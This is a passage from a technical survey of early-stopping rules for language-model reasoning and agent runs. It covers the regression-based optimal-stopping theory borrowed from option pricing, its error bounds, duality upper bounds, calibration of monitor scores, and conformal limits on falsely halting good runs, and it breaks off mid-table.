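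OS-Pruner learns when to stop from recorded solutions. After every paragraph, the researchers forced the model to answer and checked the result, so they could calculate the reward of stopping at each point. They then trained a small stopping policy to maximise the expected reward. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, accuracy and average reasoning length were as follows:

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Probe with a fixed threshold | OS-Pruner |
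|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.7% (1,219 tokens) | 87.5% (724) | 88.0% (496) |
| MATH-500 | 77.4% (3,377 tokens) | 76.9% (2,247) | 78.1% (1,325) |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 48.0% (9,873 tokens) | 47.9% (9,846) | 47.1% (9,190) |

The savings almost vanish on AIME, where the long reasoning is mostly needed. OS-Pruner also doesn't always beat thresholds. With GPT-OSS-20B, it averaged 82.7% using 2,189 tokens, while a separate language model that judged whether the reasoning was sufficient averaged 82.9% using 2,181.

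Other applications need a different reward for stopping. When a model repeatedly rewrites a program, *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) uses the score of the best version so far. That score can never fall, so the only reason to stop is the penalty for further attempts. For agents that must act quickly, *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) rewards choosing the same action the agent would choose after full reasoning, and multiplies that reward by a factor γ for each checkpoint that passes. At γ = 0.95, if the chance of choosing that action is 0.80, waiting for one more checkpoint is worthwhile only if it raises the chance to at least 0.842.

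### Reasoning past a correct answer

Continuing can also reduce accuracy, if the model abandons a correct answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every line of their reasoning. Qwen3's final answer was correct on 55.8% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Stopping at the first line that yielded a correct answer would have raised this to 77.9%. On AIME 2025, accuracy would have risen from 58.3% to 91.7%.

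This kind of stopping requires knowing the correct answer, and it counts lucky guesses as successes. A model that guesses independently among four options at ten points is right at least once 94% of the time, although no stopping rule could raise its accuracy above 25% without the answer key. Qwen3's solutions on GPQA had about 125 lines on average, which gave it many chances to guess correctly. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation because, in their tests with images, models lost correct answers more often on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. Guessing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but 77.9% is still not a realistic target for a halting rule.

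Zhou and colleagues measured the harm more directly. They forced a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to answer MATH-500 problems every 512 tokens, and 379 solutions had a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens. They sampled four new continuations from the first correct answer in each, whether or not the original solution had ended correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 96.4%, and in 348 of the 379 cases all four continuations ended with the right answer. In a separate test on complete solutions, they used the correct answers to choose the best checkpoint at which to stop each one. This improved accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, and by 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also saved 39% of the tokens, which was the main benefit of stopping early.

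The current answer can also be misleadingly bad. At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that an error had been found and giving a wrong answer. The model was then right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, almost the same as without the false hint. Agreement between successive answers is also an unsafe signal for halting, because a model may repeat the same wrong answer several times while it is still exploring, as *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) points out.

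Existing methods often stop too early. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replayed the same recorded reasoning with ten early-stopping methods. With full reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B was right 82.4% of the time on mathematics and science. Two of the most token-efficient methods, DEER and EntroCut, lowered its accuracy to 77.3%, and a trained predictor called TERMINATOR lowered it to 45.0%. One method kept the full accuracy but saved few tokens. No method was consistently best across the five models.

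The method of forcing an answer also matters. When Ehab and colleagues let the DeepSeek model write freely after stopping its reasoning, it often continued to reason in the answer. This used up some of the saved tokens and made length harder to control. Measurements of A(h) therefore have to use the same stopping procedure as the finished system, and the count of tokens used has to include those in the answer.

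## Error bounds when the halting rule is learned by regression

The best halting rule compares the fallback reward r with the continuation value C(h), which a developer usually has to estimate from recorded runs. The standard method comes from finance. The holder of an American option may, for example, sell a share at a fixed price on any day up to a deadline. Each day the holder compares the payment available now with the expected payment from waiting, which is the same problem as deciding whether to halt a run. Longstaff and Schwartz (2001), in *Valuing American Options by Simulation*, estimated the expected payment from waiting by least squares on simulated price paths. Their method, *least-squares Monte Carlo*, works the same way on runs of a language model:

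1. Collect N finished runs and describe the prefix at each decision point by a few features.
2. At the last decision point, regress the reward from finishing on the features. The fitted value is an estimate of C(h).
3. Wherever r is at least as large as the fitted value, stop the run and record r as its reward. The other runs keep the reward that they actually received.
4. Move back one decision point, subtract the cost of the step in between, and regress the recorded rewards on the features there. Continue back to the start.

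### Six runs by hand

Suppose a coding agent works in three steps, with 0.05 deducted from the reward for each step, and the fallback reward is 0.5. The only feature of a prefix is how many of two visible tests pass. Hidden tests determine the outcome after the third step. The second-to-last column gives each run's reward, minus the deductions still to come, when the rule can stop the run after step 2. The last column gives the same quantity when the rule can also stop the run after step 1.

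| Run | Tests passing after step 1 | Tests passing after step 2 | Outcome | Reward from step 2 on | Reward from step 1 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

After step 2, finishing earns 0.95 in runs 4 to 6 and −0.05 in the others. The least-squares line fitted to these rewards gives −0.05 for no passing tests, 0.45 for one and 0.95 for two. The rule therefore stops runs 1 to 4 and lets runs 5 and 6 finish. Stopping run 4 is a false halt, but finishing earns only 0.45 on average in runs with one passing test.

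After step 1, the recorded rewards minus the penalty for step 2 are 0.45 for runs 1 to 4 and 0.90 for runs 5 and 6. The new line gives 0.375, 0.60 and 0.825 for zero, one and two passing tests, so the rule stops only runs 1 and 3. Runs 2 and 4 continue because their fitted value is 0.60, although continuing yields only 0.45. The error occurs because a straight line can't stay flat from zero to one passing test and then rise. Fitting a separate average for each count would have stopped runs 2 and 4 and raised the average reward from 0.617 to 0.633.

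Before the first step, all prefixes are the same, so no regression is needed. Starting is worth 0.617 − 0.05 = 0.567, more than the fallback reward of 0.5. Finishing every run would have earned only 0.35 on average.

The fitted values determine the decisions, but the rewards carried backwards are the ones the runs received. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proposed a variant that carries back the larger of r and the fitted value. This is one-step bootstrapping, so errors in later estimates can pass to earlier ones. Egloff's *Monte Carlo Algorithms for Optimal Stopping and Statistical Learning* describes a family of methods between the two, which follow the rule for a chosen number of steps and then use the fitted value, much like n-step targets.

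### What is proved about convergence

Clément, Lamberton and Protter proved in 2002 that least-squares Monte Carlo converges in two stages. With a fixed set of features, more runs bring the result closer to what an exact calculation with those features would give. The result of that exact calculation approaches the true optimum as the number of features grows. The theorem doesn't specify how many runs a given number of features requires. Egloff points out that it also assumes the probability of stopping and continuing being equally good is zero. This assumption fails if steps are free, because continuing a hopeless run for one step and then stopping earns exactly r, the same as stopping now.

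In *Number of Paths Versus Number of Basis Functions in American Option Pricing*, Glasserman and Yu (2004) let both numbers grow together. In their main example, the state follows Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and the basis functions are polynomials up to degree K. The number of paths must then grow exponentially with K, by a factor of about 12 for each additional degree in the case they simulated. With 128,000 paths, the mean squared error of the fitted coefficients was 0.02 for K = 4, 1.5 for K = 6 and 44.7 for K = 8. The squares of the true coefficients add up to 1, so setting every coefficient to zero would have given an error of only 1. For geometric Brownian motion, a common model of share prices, the required number of paths grows exponentially with K².

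These are worst-case results, and they depend on functions that take very large values on a few extreme paths. A halting rule can avoid such functions by using bounded features, such as one indicator for each range of test counts. The error of a single regression is then roughly proportional to K/n, as with the five-interval predictor. Penalising large coefficients also helps. *Pricing American-Style Options by Monte Carlo Simulation* reports that ordinary least squares did worse than penalised methods, especially with few paths or many functions.

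A bound for the whole procedure comes from Zanger (2020), in *General Error Estimates for the Longstaff–Schwartz Least-Squares Monte Carlo Algorithm*. Let W₀ be the best achievable expected reward at the start, Ŵ₀ the method's estimate of it, and T the number of time steps. In the form given by Doriguello, Luongo and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum algorithm for stochastic optimal stopping problems with applications in finance*, the bound is

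E|Ŵ₀ − W₀| ≤ const · 6^T · { √(ln N / N) + max_t min_f ‖f − C_t‖ }

The square-root term accounts for the sampling error from N runs. The other term is the approximation error at the worst time step. In that term, f ranges over the functions that the regression can fit, and the norm is the root-mean-square error over prefixes. These functions must be bounded, and their family must have a finite VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family is.

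For T = 10, the factor 6^T is about 60 million. Even with a constant of 1 and no approximation error, getting the bound below 0.1 would take more than 10^19 runs. An approximation error of 0.046, which the five-interval predictor had, would add 2.8 million to the bound. The bound is therefore useless for rewards between 0 and 1. Doriguello and colleagues prove a version with 5^T and explicit constants, but 5^10 is still almost 10 million.

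### Why errors can compound

Most of the growth comes from fitting each regression to rewards that depend on all later decisions. Let e_t be the root-mean-square error of the fitted continuation value at decision point t, and let ε be the most that any single regression adds. A wrong decision at a later point s loses at most the error of the estimate there. The average reward carried back to t can therefore be too low by as much as the sum of all later errors, which gives

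e_t ≤ ε + e_t+1 + e_t+2 + … + e_T

The last estimate has an error of at most ε, the one before it 2ε, then 4ε, 8ε and so on. With ten decision points, the first estimate could be off by 512ε, or 5.12 if ε is 0.01. The published factors are larger than 2 per step, probably because the proofs must also control sampling errors that depend on each other. Egloff, Kohler and Todorovic (2007) explain in *A dynamic look-ahead Monte Carlo algorithm for pricing Bermudan options* that the later estimates all come from the same set of paths. Glasserman and Yu avoid that dependence by simulating new paths for every step, which would take a lot of compute with an agent.

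In the variant by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, errors only add up, as with one-step targets in TD learning, because replacing a wrong estimate with the larger of that estimate and r can't increase its error. With ten decision points, the error is therefore at most 10ε, far below the bound of 512ε. Egloff nevertheless warns that this variant may perform badly over a limited number of steps. It requires accurate continuation values at every later point, while the method of Longstaff and Schwartz requires only the right decisions there. The bound of 512ε assumes that every error in a later estimate reduces the reward by its full size, which almost never happens.

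### Only wrong decisions cost reward

Suppose r = 0.5 and a prefix has a continuation value of 0.9. An estimate of 0.6 is off by 0.3, but the run rightly continues and loses nothing. For a prefix with a continuation value of 0.52, an estimate of 0.49 is off by only 0.03, but it stops the run and loses 0.02. In general, a decision loses |C(h) − r| if the estimate is on the wrong side of r, and otherwise nothing. If no estimate is off by more than δ, only prefixes with a continuation value within δ of r can lose reward, so the expected loss at one decision point is at most

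δ · P(0 < |C(h) − r| ≤ δ)

Belomestny (2009), in *Pricing Bermudan options using nonparametric regression*, turns this into a rate of convergence. His *margin condition* limits how many prefixes are close to the threshold:

P(0 < |C(h) − r| ≤ δ) ≤ B · δ^α

B and α are positive constants, and a larger α means fewer continuation values close to r. When the condition holds, the loss at one decision point is at most B · δ^(1+α). For continuation values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and r = 0.5, it holds with B = 2 and α = 1. The loss is then at most 0.02 if the estimates are within 0.1 of the true values, and a quarter of that, 0.005, if they are within 0.05.

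The estimates in Belomestny's theorem are random, with errors of typical size γ^(−1/2), where γ grows with the number of training runs. The expected loss of the whole rule then shrinks at least as fast as γ^(−(1+α)/2). Belomestny proves that no method can improve on this rate in general, using an example in which the final reward is 0 or 1 and the reward for stopping earlier lies strictly between them, as in the halting problem.

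If no continuation value is within some fixed distance of the threshold, the loss falls exponentially with γ. The two-module example meets this condition. With the costs and fallback reward used earlier, the agent should continue after the first step if its chance of success is above 0.6, and the true chances of 0.9 and 0.3 are both 0.3 away from that threshold. With 20 training runs through a module, the estimated success rate has a standard error of about 0.07 for one module and 0.10 for the other, but by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that it is on the wrong side of 0.6 is at most 2.7%. With 50 runs, this bound is about 0.01%. A rough estimate can therefore produce an almost perfect rule, which explains why practitioners had found that the method works much better than its error bounds suggest.

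The bound on the loss is a sum over decision points, not a product. But it takes the accuracy of the estimates as given, and errors could still compound in the estimates themselves. It also requires the estimates to be accurate at almost every prefix. A monitor with a low average error may still be far off on an unusual kind of task, in which case the theorem would not apply.

### Bracketing the best achievable reward

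A developer can measure how good a learned rule is without relying on any of these rates. The simplest way is to apply the finished rule to fresh runs and average the rewards. No rule has a higher expected reward than the best rule, so this average estimates a lower bound on W₀. With 400 independent runs and rewards between 0 and 1, the average's standard error is at most 0.025.

A learned rule's reward must be measured on new runs, because the regression also fits chance outcomes in the training runs. Suppose every prefix has a 0.5 chance of success, success earns a reward of 1, finishing carries no penalty, and the fallback reward is 0.5. Every rule then has an expected reward of 0.5 on new runs. Now suppose a useless feature divides the training runs into groups, and the rule continues only in groups where more than half the runs succeeded. With two runs per group, both succeed in a quarter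 of the groups. The rule's apparent reward is 1 in those groups and 0.5 in the others, which averages 0.625. The average is 0.568 with eight runs per group and 0.520 with 100.

The 0.567 from the six-run example has the same problem, and the rule there also makes selections at two decision points. The overall error could still have either sign, because features that are too crude lower the reward while reusing the runs raises it. Belomestny notes that one usually can't tell whether an estimate based directly on the fitted continuation values is too high or too low.

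An upper bound shows how much a better rule could still gain. The obvious candidate is the average reward with perfect foresight, stopping each run at its best moment in hindsight. Caldarella and colleagues' 77.9% on GPQA is a bound of this kind, and it is loose because foresight also exploits luck. Rogers, and independently Haugh and Kogan, found a way to remove the luck in the early 2000s. Let Z_t be the reward for stopping at step t, and let M_t be any martingale that starts at 0. Its expected value is 0 whenever a rule stops, so for every halting rule τ

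E[Z_τ] = E[Z_τ − M_τ] ≤ E[ max_t (Z_t − M_t) ]

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the halting rule, so it is also an upper bound for the best rule. The ideal martingale contains the unpredictable changes in W(h), and using it makes the bound equal W₀.

In the earlier example of a low value worth waiting out, the value starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.9 with probability 0.25 or to 0.1 with probability 0.75. The fallback reward is 0.35, and steps are free. Perfect foresight would earn 1 in the 30% of runs that succeed and 0.35 in the rest, an average of 0.545. A better bound uses the change in the value, M_t = V(h_t) − 0.3, which the martingale property allows:

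| Value after the next step | Stop now | Stop after the next step | Finish | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.25 | Y − (Y − 0.3) = 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55 | Y − (Y − 0.3) = 0.3 | 0.55 |

The average of the largest entries is 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.50. The best rule earns 0.4875, so someone using it would know that they could gain at most 0.0125 more. Someone who stopped whenever V was below r would earn 0.35 and see a gap of 0.15. Using the changes in W instead of V makes the largest entry 0.4875 in both rows, which leaves no gap for the best rule.

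With a real model, the predictor's scores can't replace V, because their changes don't average to zero. Andersen and Broadie's method corrects this by sampling. Applied to a language model, it generates several alternative next steps from each prefix h_t of a test run, scores them, and subtracts their average score from the score of the step the run took. The difference has an expected value of zero even if the predictor is poor, so a poor predictor makes the upper bound looser but not invalid.

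Computing the bound for 100 runs of 50 steps, with 20 alternatives per step, requires the model to generate 100,000 extra steps, 20 times as many as in the runs themselves. *Non-Nested Monte Carlo Dual Bounds for Multi-Exercisable Options* describes the same drawback in finance, where the bound can be tight and is a good test of a stopping rule, but takes too long to compute for routine use. For halting, it would make most sense as an occasional check on whether improving the rule is worth the effort.

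### Regression now and regression later

Least-squares Monte Carlo regresses later rewards on features of the current prefix. Glasserman and Yu called this *regression now* and proposed an alternative, *regression later*, which regresses the rewards on features of the later state. It then calculates each feature's expected value given the current state and estimates C by summing these expected values with the fitted weights.

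Suppose the value after the agent's next test run is exactly 0.2 + 0.08k, where k is the number of passing tests out of 10. Two observations with different k are enough to determine this line. If the expected k given the current prefix is known to be 5, the expected value is exactly 0.6. Regressing the value on the prefix instead averages values that vary with k. If k has a standard deviation of 2, the values have a standard deviation of 0.16, and their average over 100 similar prefixes has a standard error of 0.016.

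Beutner, Pelsser and Schweizer (2013), in *Fast Convergence of Regress-Later Estimates in Least Squares Monte Carlo*, compare regression now with regression later for a single time step. With regression now, the mean squared error can't fall faster than 1/N, because the current state doesn't determine the later reward and the remaining noise has to average out. With regression later, the reward is a function of the later state, so the noise shrinks as the set of functions grows, and the error can fall much faster than 1/N.

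This speed depends on knowing the expected value of every feature exactly. In finance, formulas exist for polynomials of many simulated prices, but there is no formula for the expected number of tests that will pass after an agent's next edit. A language model gives exact probabilities for its next token, so one could calculate a feature's expected value one token ahead by summing over the whole vocabulary. But a useful decision interval covers hundreds of tokens and often a tool's output, which leaves too many possible continuations to sum over. Estimating the expectations from sampled next steps brings back an error that falls like 1/N.

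Bender and Schweizer (2020), in *'Regression Anytime' with Brute-Force SVD Truncation*, explain why regression later has not replaced regression now even in finance. Regression later is harder to implement, it restricts the choice of functions, and its most successful uses seem to be outside optimal stopping. The usual proofs also limit the fitted values to a fixed range, so the exact formula for their expectation no longer holds. A monitor that clips its scores to lie between 0 and 1 would have the same problem.

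### Which assumptions hold for text

Most of these theorems assume a Markov process. A run is Markov if its state is the full prefix, including everything the model and its tools depend on, but not if its state is a summary such as the number of passing tests. *The least squares method for option pricing revisited* (Klimek and Pitera, 2018) extends the convergence theorem of Clément, Lamberton and Protter to processes that depend on their whole history. The extended theorem requires features that could eventually represent any function of that history, and it gives no rate of convergence. *Discrete-type approximations for non-Markovian optimal stopping problems* (2017) gives error estimates for such processes, but again assumes bounded functions with a finite VC dimension.

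| Assumption | Does it hold for language-model runs? |
|---|---|
| Bounded rewards | Yes, if the total cost of a run is limited |
| Independent runs of one process | Not if runs share tasks or come from different models |
| Bounded functions with finite VC dimension | Yes for a clipped linear probe on fixed activations; for a fine-tuned network, the dimension may be too large to be useful |
| Regression reaches the lowest squared error, or nearly | Yes for linear probes; not guaranteed for networks |
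| No features that almost duplicate each other (Doriguello and colleagues) | Often not, for example with token count and number of turns |
| Continuation value changes smoothly with the features | Doubtful, since one wrong digit can turn a solution from right to wrong |

Smoothness determines how quickly the estimates in Belomestny's theorem can improve. For his local polynomial regression, with a continuation value that is smooth to second order and under his most favourable conditions, the error shrinks roughly like N^(−2/(4+d)), where N is the number of runs and d is the number of features. Halving the error takes 8 times as many runs with two features, 128 times as many with ten, and 2^1026 times as many with 2,048 activations. A probe on that many activations can succeed only if the continuation value has a much simpler form, such as depending on only a few directions among the activations.

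The halting rule is also harder to learn when it decides after every token. If a token costs 0.0001, the continuation value of a hopeless run is r − 0.0001, because the best plan after one more token is to stop. Every hopeless prefix then has a value just below the threshold, where a tiny error can flip the decision. Each mistake loses only 0.0001, but repeating it for 1,000 tokens loses 0.1. Deciding once every 1,000 tokens puts the same prefixes 0.1 below the threshold and requires far fewer regressions. However, a run that becomes hopeless just after a check continues until the next one.

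The theorems come from work on option pricing and general stopping problems, not from experiments on language models. Doriguello and colleagues list uses of least-squares Monte Carlo from life insurance to the timing of elections, but not halting a model's output. The bounds don't cover OS-Pruner or dynamic value-thresholding, because neither estimates continuation values by working backwards. Both methods could still be tested against an upper bound from duality, which holds regardless of how a rule was learned.

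## Calibration and limits on false halts

A rule that compares a score with the fallback reward needs calibrated scores. If the fallback reward is 0.5 and there is no penalty for finishing, a monitor that outputs the square of the true value wrongly halts every run with a value between 0.5 and 0.71, although squaring leaves the AUROC unchanged. A developer can convert the scores to calibrated probabilities, or use recorded runs to find a threshold that halts only, say, 5% of good runs. Such a threshold works with any score, but it doesn't show whether halting is worth more than continuing.

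### Scoring a whole sequence of forecasts

Raghu and colleagues propose the *Trajectory Proper Score* (TPS), which evaluates all the forecasts made during a run. If F_t is the forecast after step t and Y the outcome, then

TPS = Σ w_t · S(F_t, Y)

S is a strictly proper score, so its expected value is highest only when the forecast equals the true probability. The main experiments use the logarithmic score, which is ln F_t for a success and ln(1 − F_t) for a failure. This is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so all scores are negative and higher is better. The weights w_t are positive, sum to 1 and are fixed in advance. By default they favour early steps, and in a run of four steps they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

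At each step, any forecast other than V(h_t) therefore has a lower expected score. Since every weight is positive and no step can exceed its own maximum, other steps cannot offset this loss. Only the true sequence of values maximizes expected TPS, however strongly the steps depend on each other.

If an evaluator reduces a run's forecasts to one number before scoring them, reporting the true values no longer guarantees the best expected score. Suppose the true value starts at 0.5 and then moves to 0.7 or 0.3, and the evaluator applies the Brier score to the average forecast. A monitor that reports the true values averages 0.6 or 0.4. A monitor that exaggerates the second forecast to 0.9 or 0.1 averages 0.7 or 0.3, and its expected Brier score is 0.01 lower, and so better.

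Calibration error ignores resolution, because it sorts forecasts into bins and only compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of successes. After the first step of the two-module example, a constant forecast of 0.6 and the true values both have zero calibration error, but the Brier score of the true values is 0.09 lower.

Raghu and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They recorded Gemma 4 31B's stated confidence at every step of its runs, then recalibrated it with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the log-odds of the forecasts. They used one half of the runs to correct the other.

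| Benchmark | AUROC, before and after | TPS before | TPS after | TPS of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.701, 0.709 | −0.569 | −0.425 | −0.436 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.556, 0.544 | −2.642 | −0.677 | −0.679 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 0.623, 0.611 | −6.351 | −0.679 | −0.687 |

On Tau2-Bench, the stated confidence was mostly close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, although only 44% of the runs succeeded. Recalibration lowered these values to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. A rule that halts below 0.5 would have halted hardly any runs before recalibration and all of them afterwards. The AUROC changed slightly, and only because the two halves had different recalibration curves.

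TPS rose by 5.67 partly because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident errors, giving −13.8 to a forecast of 0.999999 when the run fails. The Brier version rose from −0.543 to −0.243. A constant forecast scored −0.247, so recalibration corrected the probabilities but left them with almost no information about which runs would succeed.

### Tracking a belief over many prefixes

Combining evidence from successive prefixes can also improve the probabilities without improving the ranking. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, assume that a solution is always in either a reliable or an unreliable state. After each new piece of text, their tracker allows for a possible change of state and then updates the odds:

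new odds = predicted odds × P(observation | reliable) / P(observation | unreliable)

The observation can be a confidence score, a phrase that signals self-correction, or a pattern in the hidden activations. If the predicted odds of the reliable state are 1.5 and the observation is twice as common in the unreliable state, the odds fall to 0.75 and the belief falls from 0.60 to 0.43. If the formula counts the same warning three times and the state doesn't change, the belief falls to 0.16. This is a real risk because successive prefixes share most of their text, while the formula treats their observations as independent given the state. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the model is misspecified in this respect.

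They tested it on solutions to four sets of mathematics problems. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, 134 problems with four solutions each, tracking a confidence score lowered the Brier score by 0.156 compared with a moving average of the scores, but the AUROC was only 0.017 above the best simple baseline. On AIME 2025, the Brier score fell by 0.182, but the AUROC was 0.107 below the best simple baseline. The Brier gains were less consistent against a calibrated version of the latest score, so calibration probably accounts for much of the improvement.

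Improving the rankings required other evidence. Using phrases in the text raised the AUROC on the hard MATH-500 problems by 0.110, or by 0.069 compared with a classifier that had similar information from the same prefix. No type of observation helped on AIME.

Song and colleagues also used the beliefs to flag wrong solutions early. On RIMO-N's olympiad problems, this saved 48% to 55% of the computation spent on wrong solutions, at false-positive rates of 45% to 51%. Refusing a random half of the problems would have done almost as well. They claim no limit on false halts, which a developer might want given these rates.

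### Fifty chances to halt a good run

Suppose a monitor checks a run fifty times, and each check has a 1% chance of halting a good run. If the checks are independent, a good run survives all of them with probability 0.99^50, or 0.61, so the monitor halts 39% of good runs. Real checks are correlated because neighbouring prefixes are similar. The share of good runs halted could be as low as 1%, if every check flags the same runs, or as high as 50%, if no two checks flag the same run.

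Calibrating a monitor's scores does not guarantee the intended false-halt rate. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) recalibrated the scores of several agent monitors and halted a run when its score fell below α, the intended rate. The actual rate still exceeded α in some tests. This can happen even when each run is checked only once, because calibration concerns how many runs with a given score succeed, whereas the false-halt rate is the share of successful runs that are halted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs would succeed, and 800 of the runs get a calibrated score of 0.05. About 40 of those 800 would succeed, so halting them all would stop 40 of the 100 successes.

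The simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted rate of false halts among the checks, so a 5% limit over fifty checks allows 0.1% for each. This keeps the overall rate within the limit, but it is stricter than necessary when the checks overlap, and finding such extreme thresholds takes many calibration runs.

### A threshold from each run's lowest score

A good run is halted falsely if its lowest score is below the threshold, however often the monitor looks. This turns many checks into one:

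1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Score each of them at every point where the monitor would check, and record the lowest score.
3. Sort these n lowest scores and let k be α(n + 1), rounded down. The threshold is the k-th smallest.
4. Halt a new run the first time its score is below the threshold.

With 99 successful runs and α = 0.05, k is 5. If the next successful run comes from the same source, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The rule halts the run only if that score is among the lowest five, which happens with a probability of at most 5%. This method is called *conformal calibration*. The 5% limit on false halts holds even if the monitor's scores are useless, but the rule would then halt few of the bad runs.

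*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method, which sets a threshold from each run's most extreme score, with the Bonferroni correction. The test used an image generator that sometimes reproduces its training images. The monitor checked each image at 18 stages, with a 5% limit on false alarms. Bonferroni needs at least 359 calibration runs for this, while the extreme-score method needs only 19. With one of the two signals tested, the false-alarm rate was 1.7% for Bonferroni and 5.0% for the extreme-score method. Both methods caught over 99% of the copied images, but the extreme-score method caught them earlier. With the other signal, the timing was almost the same.

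*StopLoss* (2026), which trains agents to predict failure, sets the threshold to halt at most a chosen share of the successful calibration runs. With 90 runs and a 5% target, that permits four halts. But the next successful run could be halted with probability 5/91, or 5.5%, because its score may fall between those of the fourth and fifth runs. Using n + 1 in step 3 avoids this small excess over the target.

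The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 19 runs, the threshold has a 14% chance of halting more than a tenth of all successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore use a stricter version that keeps the rate below α with a chosen confidence. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 successful runs.

A single threshold tends to halt long runs because they have more chances to reach a low score. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) gives each step of a robot's run its own threshold, chosen so that a new successful run crosses none of them with probability 1 − α. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which monitors groups of agents, replaces each score with its percentile among scores at the same step. It uses the same runs to calculate the percentiles and set the threshold, so the paper calls its α of 5% nominal, not guaranteed.

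### Tests that stay valid at every look

If the true value is known, a monitor can limit false halts without any calibration runs. Let θ be the overall success rate, and let M_t measure how much more typical the prefix is of failed runs than of successful ones:

M_t = P(h_t | failure) / P(h_t | success) = (1 − V(h_t)) / V(h_t) · θ / (1 − θ)

M starts at 1. In the two-module example, opening the wrong module raises it to 3.5 and opening the right one lowers it to 1/6. A quarter of the successful runs go through the wrong module, so the average among successful runs is 0.25 × 3.5 + 0.75 × 1/6 = 1. M is thus a martingale among runs that will succeed, like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game. *Ville's inequality* then gives

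P(M_t ever reaches 1/α | success) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler starts with 1 and leaves as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The expected final wealth is at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. For θ = 0.6, M reaches 20 when the value falls to 0.07. Halting there stops at most 5% of the good runs, however many times the monitor checks. Ordinary p-values don't have this guarantee, and *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes their failure under data-dependent stopping as the main obstacle to using them in sequential tests.

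In practice M has to be estimated. Sadhuka and colleagues fit a classifier at each step to the monitor's scores so far and convert its output into M. Since the estimate contains errors, they don't rely on 1/α but set the threshold from the highest M in each successful calibration run. On HotpotQA, with a permitted false-halt rate of 40%, the results were as follows:

| Rule | Good runs halted | Failed runs halted |
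|---|---|---|
| Original scores, fixed threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated M, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Original scores, threshold from calibration runs | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated M, threshold from calibration runs (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |

Calibration runs kept the rate of false halts within the limit, and M made the test better at catching failures. On competition mathematics, E-valuator kept 86% of the original accuracy with 84% of the tokens. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have kept 84% of the accuracy with the same number of tokens. Its best result on any dataset was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

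Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, use no calibration data. Their signal measures how long a model's intermediate answer has stayed the same. An imaginary gambler bets that the signal will be above its own slow-moving average, and the model stops and answers once the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. If the signal has no upward tendency, the probability of stopping this way is at most α. Lee and colleagues point out that this bound does not limit the rate of wrong answers, because an answer can become stable and still be wrong.

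They tested three models on four mathematics benchmarks. Using at most half the tokens, their method averaged 56.7% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for the best conformal method and 72.6% for full reasoning. The method used no calibration data, but a developer who needs a limit on wrong answers still has to collect some.

### Certifying the beginning of a solution

*Conformal risk control* extends the same reasoning to any error that can only become more common as the threshold is relaxed. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, use it to decide how much of a finished solution to keep. Their method, CROP, gives each step a risk score and keeps all steps before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold λ. An error occurs if the kept part contains a step that annotators marked as wrong. Let L_i(λ) be 1 if this happens in calibration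 solution i and 0 otherwise. CROP chooses the largest λ for which

(1 + Σ L_i(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration solutions and α = 0.05, CROP's threshold can leave a marked error in the kept part of at most four solutions. If the new solution also has an error in its kept part at this threshold, at most five of the 100 solutions do. Each of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of an error in the new solution's kept part is at most 5%.

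This guarantee limits the mistakes that get through but not the good work that CROP discards. The same formula can limit false halts if L_i is 1 whenever the rule halts a run that would have succeeded. The bound then applies to false halts as a share of all runs. If 60% of runs succeed, falsely halting 3% of all runs means halting 5% of the successful ones.

The main experiments used 2,819 solutions to arithmetic and school mathematics problems, with 1,006 marked errors. At α = 0.05, Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with a rule that keeps or rejects whole solutions:

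| Problems | Steps kept, whole solutions | Steps kept, CROP | Distance from the ideal cut, whole solutions | Distance from the ideal cut, CROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
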